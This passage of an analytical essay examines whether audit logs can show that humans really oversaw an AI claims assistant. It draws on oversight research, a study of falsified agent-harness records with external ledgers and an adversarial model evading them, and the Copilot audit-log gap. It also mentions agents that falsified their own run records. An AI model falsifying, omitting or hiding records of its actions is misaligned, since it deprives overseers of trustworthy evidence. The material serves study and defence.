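That seems too strict, since Article 14 expressly covers overriding the output "in any particular situation", which fairly describes R-06's job. But the paper is right that a manager who really monitors the assistant may prevent more harm than a reviewer who approves every draft out of habit. A log of 400 approvals would still make the reviewer look like the better safeguard.

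### Conditions for a real chance to intervene

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. If R-06 refuses, the money stays put.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the risk and how to avert it. R-06 has seen the exclusions clause and knows that burst heaters are a common source of error.
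- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to catch mistakes, and isn't mainly trying to clear the queue before lunch.

These conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough in a given job. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give the person influence. At the insurer, the assistant might send a refused draft to one reviewer after another until somebody approves it. The log would then contain a genuine override followed by the payment that R-06 had tried to stop.

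The chance to intervene also has to come early enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that an agent that asks a person only after doing something irreversible is notifying them, not giving them control. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, reports an override gap unless the person can disregard, override and reverse an output, each within the time available for a response. Reversal may not be possible with q-7316, because once an instant transfer has reached the policyholder's account, the insurer would probably have to ask for the money back. A wrongly refused claim is easier to correct, provided somebody notices it.

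Record-keeping can make oversight worse. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output through if they doubt they could justify rejecting it. R-06 approved q-7316 with the reason field blank. If the review screen requires a written reason for a refusal but not for an approval, approving takes less work and is less likely to lead to an awkward conversation. The insurer could ask for a reason in both cases, or in neither.

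### Rules that people cannot carry out

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can do what these policies require. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful", but together they suggest that the reviewer should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

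Green compares each of these with the research. People who are free to override algorithms often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations have sometimes made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the output. Outside the laboratory, police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate, and judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. A log with many overrides is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight by itself.

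He thinks the task itself is the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that oversight rules legitimise systems that agencies should fix or abandon. When people worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, officials can point to the human who has the last word. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county has argued that the algorithm has few if any unintended adverse effects because staff are willing to use their own discretion. Vendors and managers can also praise an algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it doesn't. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief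 blamed sloppy investigative work. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wrote about governments, but he says much of his analysis applies elsewhere. The insurer's log could easily serve the same purpose, since a regulator who sees 400 recorded reviews may feel less need to ask whether the assistant is good enough to decide claims.

Green's evidence is limited, since most of it concerns risk scores and similar predictions, not assistants that draft an answer and cite a policy clause. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use AI agents, notes that much of the empirical work on oversight uses artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. Some findings are more encouraging, including an evaluation Green cites in which Allegheny County's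 staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. I conclude only that the insurer needs evidence that R-06 can oversee the assistant, not that R-06 can't.

Green proposes something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with experiments showing that people can oversee it and make better decisions with its help. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This would also deal with algorithms that are objectionable even when they are accurate, a problem that good reviewers cannot fix. Critics raise this objection to facial recognition used for mass surveillance.

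### Blame without control

Blaming operators is much older than AI. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, which was the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and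 the warning came back.

Searchers recovered the flight recorders in 2011, and investigators reconstructed the last minutes in detail. Their report described several causes, including training and the way the aircraft gave feedback to the crew, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Some stories mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. People misjudged how much control the pilots had, even with an excellent record of what the pilots did.

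Elish finds the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Within days, television stations were repeatedly showing footage of the safety driver glancing down before the impact, but the public didn't learn about the software failures until a preliminary report came out two months later. The car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

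Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, for example, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, not legal liability.

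If the €3,800 turns out to be a mistake, R-06 will be the only person in the insurer's log who can be blamed. The log doesn't record who decided how many drafts one reviewer should handle. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for averting a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If R-06 lacked any of these, the approval is not evidence that oversight was effective or that R-06 was at fault.

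### The relation that the log leaves out

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) turns the complaint about approvals into a test that an auditor can apply to a record. He considers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, not broader judgements such as whether a system is fair. Under his test, a record answers a question if some procedure, applied to the record alone, gives the correct answer in every case within the question's scope. For questions with legal consequences, he argues, the record must contain both the legal type of the event, such as "disclosure of protected data", and the relation on which the answer depends, such as where the data came from or whether a permission was still valid.

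Suppose one AI agent in a bank reads confidential documents about a merger and another sends a message to the trading desk. Both actions are permitted. The bank has a problem only if information from the documents reached the desk, and a list of the two actions doesn't show whether it did. The record would have to mark the documents as confidential and the desk as barred from receiving them (the types), and show whether the message drew on the documents (the relation).

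One of Janssen's other questions is whether a human was able to intervene. The answer depends on whether somebody had both the authority and a usable window of time at the moment of decision. For q-7316, the insurer's log has R-06 opening the item at 10:09:31, approving it at 10:09:40, and the money leaving at 10:09:44. At least three different mornings would produce those entries:

1. The payment waits for a decision, however long it takes, and R-06 may refuse any payment up to €5,000.
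2. Somebody has put a time limit on the hold, so the payment system will send the money at 10:09:44 whatever R-06 does.
3. The payment waits, but R-06 may refuse only payments below €3,000. Larger refusals need a team leader, who is on holiday.

On the first morning, R-06 could intervene. On the second, R-06 had 13 seconds after opening the item, which is too little time if reading the draft and the two policy clauses carefully takes two minutes. On the third, R-06 had plenty of time but no authority. Since the log is the same each time, no procedure can determine from it whether R-06 could intervene. The argument has the same form as Zhao and colleagues' proof about missing entries, except that here no entry is missing.

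The insurer can fix this by recording what authority R-06 had that morning, when R-06 could first act, and when the decision became final. A staff list printed in December is not enough, because R-06's powers may have changed since September. The record should also identify R-06 as a person responsible for oversight, so that nobody mistakes an automated approval for a human one. Janssen does not specify how long a usable window has to be, but the insurer could time some careful reviewers and use their times as a standard.

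Janssen treats these fields as necessary but not sufficient, since a record could have every one and still be false or selective, or describe an incompetent reviewer. He also separates integrity from what he calls answerability, since a sealed log may be provably unchanged and still leave the question unanswered. A bare log might therefore satisfy part of the logging duty in Article 12 without being able to show that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible. He does not claim that the Act prescribes a particular format.

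I think the criterion is useful because a list of approvals seems enough to show whether a human was able to intervene, and because an engineer can use the criterion to decide which fields to add. It is arguably almost true by definition, though. Janssen assumes a log without authority or time windows and then shows that it can't be used to answer questions about either, which Nian and colleagues' result about missing fields already implies.

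Janssen has planned an experiment with three panels of experts in fields such as auditing and data protection. One panel would get only an action log, one would also get a graph of where information came from, and one would get records with both legal types and relations. All would answer the same questions, with "cannot determine" as an option. If the panel with only the log did as well on relational questions as the panel with the full records, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version contains no results, and he had not yet recruited anyone. A poor score for the first panel would not be very surprising, since its records lack the relevant facts by design. How often its members answer "yes" or "no" anyway would be more interesting.

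### The reply from defenders of logging

People who believe in complete records can accept nearly all of this and call it an argument for better records. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on one of the European Commission's online forums, contains a good version of this reply, though the contributors were speaking for themselves and not for the Commission. Thokozile Phiri began with a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asked whether the hospital could show six months later what the clinician had seen and whether intervention had been possible. Royce Priem answered that these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can reconstruct them later unless a system captures them then.

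For q-7316, the extra fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shown to R-06 | Draft, amount and clause 4.1; clause 4.3 (exclusions) behind a link |
| R-06's activity | Item open for 9 seconds; link to clause 4.3 not opened |
| R-06's authority | May refuse or change payments up to €5,000; valid at 10:09:40 |
| State of the payment | Held until a decision; no automatic release |
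| Decision final from | 10:09:44, when the bank accepted the order |

If these entries are accurate, an auditor can rule out the second and third mornings and conclude that R-06 had the authority and the time to intervene. The auditor can also see that R-06 approved the claim without opening the exclusions, which is far more informative than "approved unchanged". This doesn't prove carelessness, because R-06 may know clause 4.3 by heart. Timings, override rates and planted errors may help show whether R-06 exercised any judgement.

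Current proposals for richer records tend to describe the machine in more detail than the person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) does call for recording the permissions in force, the policy version and any overrides, which would help with the question of authority. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for AI coding agents that can include the models, tools and full log of each session. Human reviewers appear in an optional field as logins or email addresses. In the paper's example, the accountable owner and the reviewer have the same address.

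Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for managing such records, but they are right that nobody can judge a session they cannot retrieve. This is the strongest part of the defence. An experiment can measure how often reviewers like R-06 catch mistakes, and an auditor can test today whether the refuse button works, but neither can establish what R-06 was able to do about q-7316 in September. Green's alternative also needs records, since he wants agencies to track overrides and check them for racial disparities.

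But richer records could make Elish's problem worse. The insurer could prove that R-06 never opened the exclusions clause, but would still have no record of who put the clause behind a link or how many drafts R-06 had to clear that morning. Those decisions need entries too, with the names of the managers who made them. The approvals ledger that Ojewale and colleagues propose could hold these entries, although managers might be less willing to record their own decisions.

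## Whether records written by the system match what happened

The fuller record of q-7316 would show that R-06 never opened the exclusions clause. But the insurer's review software would write that record as well as the short log, so an auditor who distrusts the short log has no obvious reason to trust the longer one. It would help to know how often such software records something wrong and whether a reader would notice.

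Dai and colleagues tried to measure both in their preprint *Hearsay*, using AI agents that repair faulty computer code. They ran fourteen repair tasks twice on each of five harnesses and kept their own record of each run to compare with the harness's. Eight of the tasks use invented data to re-create faults from production systems. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real programming problems. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, and a repeat of all 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 and three of the harnesses.

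### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen frameworks for coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three partly meet that standard because they keep a lasting audit log. Fourteen either keep no lasting record of a session or rewrite or delete the record in normal use.

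Language models did the scoring and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. Human annotators agreed with 26 of the 33 verdicts they checked, slightly below the researchers' 80% minimum, but none of those verdicts concerned outside records. The support for the finding on outside records comes from a second vendor's model, which rescored all sixteen frameworks and found none that qualified.

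Programmers using these frameworks are usually present while the agent works, so it is not very surprising that the designers gave little thought to a stranger reading the record months later. The study left out Claude Code, whose source code is not public. It also examined only software, so it would miss any outside record that an organisation adds to a harness, such as an insurer's bank statement.

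### A valid seal on a false record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a seal protects against a harness that falsifies its own records. They modified aider, one of the five harnesses, to do this while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a closing paragraph that the model had never written, according to which the agent had re-run the tests and all of them had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check.

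That result was predictable. The invented paragraph was also convincing, which is more worrying. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to explain what happened in those 14 runs, it quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

### What an honest harness loses

The unmodified SWE-agent harness leaves rejected replies out of its saved record. In its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, are missing from the record. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept, and in 14 it had added a setting that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

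SWE-agent rejected at least 35 of the missing calls, so they never ran. Their absence is harmless to a reader who only wants a list of completed actions, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what the agent attempted, such as whether it tried to open a forbidden file before opening a permitted one.

The researchers found that 33 of their 395 unaltered records would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of those, about a third of its 90 records, while the other harnesses produced 2 among their 305. An auditor could therefore learn very little about any particular agent's logs from an average loss rate for "AI agent logs".

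The rate also changed with the model. SWE-agent produced misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5 (19 on a fuller count). The logging code was the same each time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 more often sent replies that the code discards. The insurer should test its logger again whenever it switches to a new model, even if the logger hasn't changed.

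### Readers who explain the fault and miss the forgery

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers could use the records to find faults in the code, and whether they would notice a false record. They gave the records from the first 140 runs to three language models and asked what had been wrong with the code. Five volunteers looked for the fault in 14 of the runs. Their script also made 115 altered copies by leaving out, changing or adding a message. The models and a panel of twenty other volunteers had to say whether each copy was genuine.

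| Reader | Named the fault in the code | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| Human volunteers | 11 of 14 runs | 36.5% | 9.6% |

The records are useful for finding faults. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 17% of runs when it had only the finished code. It reached 64% with the failing test's output and the list of code changes, neither of which the harness had written, and 91% when it also had the record. The exact rate depends on who grades the answers. The 91% is the majority verdict of three model graders, which individually gave between 72% and 97%. Each of these graders shares a vendor with one of the readers or with a model that drove the runs. Human graders agreed with the majority on 84 of 100 answers.

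Readers were much worse at spotting alterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the unaltered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but it missed half of the altered records.

Claude Sonnet 5's false-alarm rate of 5.2% would be a problem too. If somebody had altered 100 of the insurer's 10,000 records, then at the rates in the table it would flag about 49 of them and 515 genuine ones, so fewer than one in eleven of its alarms would be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would find about 85 of the altered records but flag more than 4,100 genuine ones.

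Asking more directly helps detect some kinds of falsehood. When the researchers asked whether each aider record was a faithful account, Claude Sonnet 5 identified all 14 with the invented paragraph and named the paragraph each time. An invented entry may conflict with the entries around it, and these records contained no output from the tests that the paragraph described. A missing reply often leaves no such sign. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones.

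The models also overstated the independent support for their evidence. They had to label each passage they cited according to whether something other than the agent's own words supported it. They labeled 87% to 96% of their citations as supported, but only 41% to 69% met the researchers' fixed rules for such support. Even those rules accept tool output that the harness itself had saved, and only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material that the harness had not written. If the insurer's auditor uses a language model to read the log, and its output states that the record "confirms" R-06's approval, the auditor should check who wrote the passage it relied on.

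### A ledger at two boundaries

Dai and colleagues then built a second record. A harness has to call a model and act on its environment by starting programs and changing files, so they recorded both activities. A relay logs every request from the harness to the model and every reply, while another program logs the processes started and the files changed. Both write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public timestamping service dates the ledger.

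Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log, message by message and in both directions. Suppose the assistant's reply to q-7316 was "pay €3,800" and the harness logged it as "pay €2,300". The software would report that the €3,800 reply in the ledger is missing from the log, and that the model never produced the €2,300 reply in the log. Neither check requires a reader to judge which version sounds plausible.

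Some mismatches are legitimate, because a harness may record text that was never sent to the model, such as a note that an action did not run. Each record format therefore needs a short list of exemptions, and what is on that list greatly affects the results.

The researchers tested the comparison on 115 altered records that they had not used when writing their matching rules for each format. It detected 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. But with only the exemptions they had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. They cut these false alarms to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. Adding exemptions this way makes a low false-alarm rate easy to achieve, so that result is less convincing than the 109 detections.

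The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing messages in 15 of the 84, but these were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, the software flagged every one, so lax rules don't explain the absence of false alarms.

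With no false alarms in 84 records, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. For the insurer, that could mean 350 false alarms a month. Later tests of two more harnesses under the same rules produced no false alarms on 56 unaltered records and correct findings on 52 of 56 alterations. With no false alarms in 140 records overall, the upper limit falls to about 2%.

The researchers also used a language model to attack the system. They gave it the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the ledger, and had it try to add one fabrication to each of 100 records without triggering an alarm. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same run in a new place, and all of them went undetected because the software checked only whether the model in that run had ever produced the sentence. A one-line repair lets each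 genuine sentence count only once. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original version had passed.

The second record needs to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks, although the researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much. The relay delayed each model call by only about a thousandth of a second.

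### A harness that lies to the model

A harness can put false information in the messages it sends to the model, and a ledger of those messages will record it. Dai and colleagues built a harness that replaced the output of failed tests with passing results before either the model or the ledger received it, so the model-side ledger showed failed tests as passing.

Comparing the system's records with the environment's ledger exposed the falsified test results. Every program returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and a failed test returns a different code from a successful one. The ledger held the true codes. Of the 14 runs, 11 had a failing result to falsify, and the comparison exposed all 11. It raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

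Giving a reader the ledger worked less well. The agent repaired the code in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. For the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported from the harness's record alone that the fault remained, but when it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported that the agent had fixed both. The ledger accurately recorded what the harness had returned to the agent, including the false results. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how a second record can mislead a reader who treats every line in it as fact.

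### What the ledger still misses

The ledger can't expose a false version of the instructions that a harness sends to its model, because the comparison does not cover that part of the record. It is also weak at the end of a run. The last tool output never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code, not the text. One of the two alterations that went undetected in the GPT-5.5 runs was a final test result changed from "failed" to "passed".

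An insurer would most want outside evidence about the end of the process. In q-7316, the payment system reports "€3,800 sent" after the model has finished, so a ledger of model traffic would not contain that message.

The ledger's accuracy also depends on the honesty of the operator who runs it. In the experiment, the researchers were the only operator, and they were honest. They confined the GPT-5.5 runs to a network with no way around the relay and retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. These matched too, but a dishonest operator could have falsified the ledger entries for the remaining calls, and there would have been no provider copies to contradict them.

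*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies a similar principle to safety tests. It uses evidence from channels the agents cannot manipulate, including snapshots of the environment before and after each run, rather than the agents' self-reports. The researchers control the whole environment and use mock services. This setup protects the evidence from a misbehaving agent, but a customer of a real company must also consider whether the company might misbehave.

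Every task in *Hearsay* involved repairing code and lasted no more than seven minutes. That makes the comparison relatively easy, since nearly everything important passes through a model call, a program or a file. In a claims department, work also happens over the telephone, on shared screens and in conversations between colleagues. The general finding about who writes the record probably still applies there, because it does not depend on the subject of the work, but the detection rates may not.

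### The gap in Copilot's audit log

A commercial product had the same problem in 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can summarise a company's documents for an employee. When it does, the company's audit log should show that Copilot read the document on that employee's behalf. In some cases, Copilot returned a summary but the log did not show the access.

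In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio describes how he found this gap in the log. On 4 July 2025, he was testing a feature that depended on the log and noticed that entries he expected were missing. He then found that users could also cause the gap deliberately, without special skill. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way and left no trace in the log.

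Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still indicated that its staff were trying to reproduce the fault. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish the next day. It rated the flaw "important", the level below "critical", but did not give it a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Its first reason was that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix. It later said that only critical flaws in such services get a number. On 14 August, it told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

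This account of Microsoft's reasons comes from Korman. He strongly disagreed with them, though he accepts that the second was consistent with Microsoft's policy. heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, adds that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had drawn attention to the logging fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If so, the fault was public for about a year before Microsoft fixed it.

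The fix could not restore the missing entries. A hospital that used the log to investigate who had read a patient's file in June 2025 would still have an incomplete record, and would not know it unless someone there had read about the fault in the technology press. Microsoft's decision not to tell customers therefore did more lasting damage to the log's value as evidence than the fault itself. If Microsoft had announced the affected period, an investigator could at least have treated a missing entry from that time as "unknown" instead of "no access".

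Nobody has published how many accesses went unrecorded. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes no specific harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company would have used the missing log entries to discover any harm.

Another Microsoft product had a logging problem similar to Copilot's. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain agent settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not produce the expected log events. Microsoft's documentation listed such administrative actions as logged by default. An auditor who relied on the documentation would have taken the lack of an event as evidence that nobody had changed those settings.

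### Accident and intent

Some omissions are deliberate and proper. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft designed its main audit log to hold only metadata about Copilot's use, such as which service someone used, not the text of prompts. An auditor who knows this can look for the text elsewhere.

The gaps in SWE-agent and Copilot look like accidents. SWE-agent's code discards a reply before saving it, which is a common programming mistake, and its developers have nothing obvious to gain from it. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft intended to lose entries either. But anyone who learns how to trigger an accidental gap can use it to conceal activity deliberately. And whatever caused the fault in Copilot, Microsoft chose not to tell its customers about it.

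An auditor who has a second record can look for signs of intent by comparing the missing entries with the rest. Suppose the bank's statement shows 250 large payments in September, of which ten turned out to be wrong and ten have no entry in the insurer's log. If entries vanish at random, the two groups will usually have no payments in common, or perhaps one. If they have six in common, chance is an extremely poor explanation, because it would produce an overlap that large only about once in eight million cases.

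Even this would not prove intent. A crash during a payment could both corrupt the amount and destroy the entry. The auditor would look for signs of a crash at those times, check whether anyone had changed the logging code or its settings, and compare the current log with an outside checkpoint from September. If the entries were in the log when the insurer deposited the checkpoint and disappeared after the first complaint, a crash is a much less likely explanation. The agent itself might also have tampered with the log, as some agents falsified the records of their own runs in 2026.

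### Evidence from live systems

The experiment with coding agents cannot show how common either kind of gap is in practice, because Dai and colleagues made the false records themselves and almost all the accidental losses came from one harness. The known commercial gaps were found because someone happened to be looking. Some practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues described falsified records, which shows that deliberate falsification happens but not how often.

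The missing evidence on accidental gaps would be fairly easy to collect. Several operators could each compare their model provider's list of a month's calls with their own log, then publish the number of calls and the number without a log entry. They should name the harness, its version and the model, because the SWE-agent results changed so much between models. If about one entry in a thousand goes missing, a month of 10,000 calls would contain roughly ten gaps, enough to start looking for causes. The operators would have to collect the provider's copies before it deletes them and check that its list is complete.

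Vendors could also contribute by reporting gaps in their logs. For Copilot, it would be useful to know how many file accesses had no log entry, how many customers were affected and when this happened. Microsoft may be able to estimate this if its storage service separately recorded which files Copilot read.

Deliberate falsification is harder to measure, because an operator that falsifies its log is unlikely to volunteer for a study. A regulator would have to choose operators at random, obtain the bank's or provider's records directly, and arrive without warning. If it inspected 60 operators this way and found no falsified log, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of operators falsify theirs, provided its inspections would detect falsification. An operator that alters one entry a year could easily pass, so inspectors should concentrate on disputed decisions, where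 the operator has a motive to change the record.

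## Whether logs can show that a reviewer exercised judgement

Even if a surprise inspection found that every entry in the insurer's September log was genuine, the log would not show whether R-06 exercised judgement. Very different reviewers could produce the same 8 overrides and 392 approvals, so the insurer would be wrong to cite the overrides as proof of judgement, as would a policyholder's lawyer who cited the approvals as proof that there was none.

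### What a 2% override rate can mean

An override rate combines three quantities:

- e, the share of drafts that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches
- f, the share of correct drafts that the reviewer overrides by mistake

The override rate is e·d + (1 − e)·f. For the insurer, it is 8 out of 400, or 2%. At least three different kinds of reviewer could produce that rate.

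| Reviewer | Wrong drafts | Caught | Correct drafts overridden | Overrides logged | Mistakes let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 (e = 2%) | 8 (d = 100%) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Poor | 40 (e = 10%) | 8 (d = 20%) | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Useless | 20 (e = 5%) | 0 (d = 0%) | 8 (f ≈ 2%) | 8 | 20 |

An expert who read the 8 overrides could rule out the useless reviewer, whose overrides were all mistaken. To tell the careful reviewer from the poor one, somebody has to find out how many of the 392 approved drafts were wrong. The log doesn't include that number, because it has no entries for mistakes that nobody noticed.

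Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. He argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing, whatever the process document says. This is a good test, but the error rate must be measured independently of the reviewer's own decisions.

The override rate can also change while the reviewer stays the same, because e describes only the review queue, not all 10,000 answers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule sending answers that scored below 0.99 to a human would have flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

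At those rates, the insurer's queue would hold either 90 or 4,100 drafts a month. A reviewer with 13 hours a month could give each draft nearly nine minutes in the first case and about 11 seconds in the second. An engineer could therefore make a conscientious reviewer look careless just by changing the set-up.

### Planting known mistakes

The insurer can measure d directly by adding drafts it knows are wrong. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

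Suppose a team outside the claims department adds 30 such drafts to R-06's September queue. Some cite the wrong clause, some ignore an exclusion and some get the amount wrong. They look like ordinary drafts to R-06, but the payment system has a list of them and will not pay them. R-06 catches 6 of the 30, or 20%. With so few tests, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 37%.

That is enough to rule out the careful reviewer in the table, who would have caught all 30. It also gives a rough count of the real mistakes. If R-06 catches 20% of them and caught 8, there were about 40, and about 32 went through. Across the interval, the number that went through ranges from about 13 to about 76. The insurer would need more seeded errors to narrow this range, but it would already know that the review step has a serious problem.

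The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, and often they won't be. Suppose half the claims are simple and half are difficult. On simple claims, the assistant errs 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors. On difficult claims, the assistant errs 18% of the time and the reviewer misses 90%. If errors are planted evenly across all claims, the reviewer will miss 50% of them. But nine in ten of the assistant's own errors are in difficult claims, so the reviewer misses 82% of the assistant's errors overall.

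Ghanem calls the ratio between these two miss rates the coincident-failure ratio. Here it is 82/50, or 1.64. A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewer is no worse at catching the assistant's errors than at catching anyone else's. He developed the measure mainly for AI models that write and check software, but he applies it to people too, because a person who reads the machine's answer first may adopt its assumptions. The insurer can reduce the problem by copying mistakes the assistant has made before.

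Seeding may also change what it measures. People tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, so Ghanem recommends seeding errors partly to keep reviewers alert. If R-06 becomes more careful in months with seeded errors, the result will overstate how well they review in other months. An insurer that wants both alert reviewers and an accurate figure should seed errors every month.

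### Having someone else review the same cases

A second reviewer can look for mistakes that the assistant actually made. The insurer draws 50 of the 392 approved drafts at random and gives a different claims handler the policyholders' messages and the policies, but not the assistant's answers or R-06's decisions. If R-06 is the poor reviewer from the table, 32 of the 392 approvals are wrong, and a sample of 50 would include at least one of them more than 98% of the time. At two minutes each, the 50 cases would take 100 minutes.

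The second reviewer will miss some errors too. If that person reads all 400 cases, the overlap between the errors the two reviewers found helps estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the second reviewer finds 20 errors, of which R-06 had caught 4. R-06 therefore caught about a fifth of the errors that somebody else could find. Since R-06 caught 8 in all, the total is probably about 40. If both reviewers overlook the same difficult errors, the true total is higher.

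Some claims have no clearly right answer, and two honest experts may disagree about whether a leak was "sudden". The insurer should let the second reviewer mark a case as arguable, and should count only clear mistakes against R-06.

### An answer recorded before the AI's answer

The review screen could also ask for R-06's view before revealing the draft. For q-7316, R-06 would see the policy and the message about the water heater, enter "covered" or "not covered" and an amount, and only then see the assistant's figure of €3,800. Ghanem recommends this, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people over-relied on the machine less when the design made them form a judgement first.

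This records what R-06 thought without help, which a bare approval does not. Combined with seeded errors, it can also show why a mistake got through. If R-06 writes "not covered" and then approves a planted draft that says "covered", R-06 spotted the problem and deferred to the machine. If R-06 writes "covered" as well, the more likely explanation is that R-06 doesn't know the exclusion. The insurer would deal with the first problem by changing the review process and the second by training R-06.

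Recording a first answer takes nearly as long as deciding the claim without an assistant, which removes much of the reason for having one. The insurer might therefore require a first answer for only one draft in ten, chosen at random.

### What review time can rule out

Review time is the easiest indicator to collect, but it can only rule out a full reading, not confirm one. An adult reads roughly four words a second, or about 36 words in nine seconds. If the draft and the two clauses of q-7316 run to 400 words, R-06 did not read them all in the nine seconds between opening the item and approving it. R-06 may have known the clauses already, but the insurer cannot claim that R-06 read the whole item on that screen.

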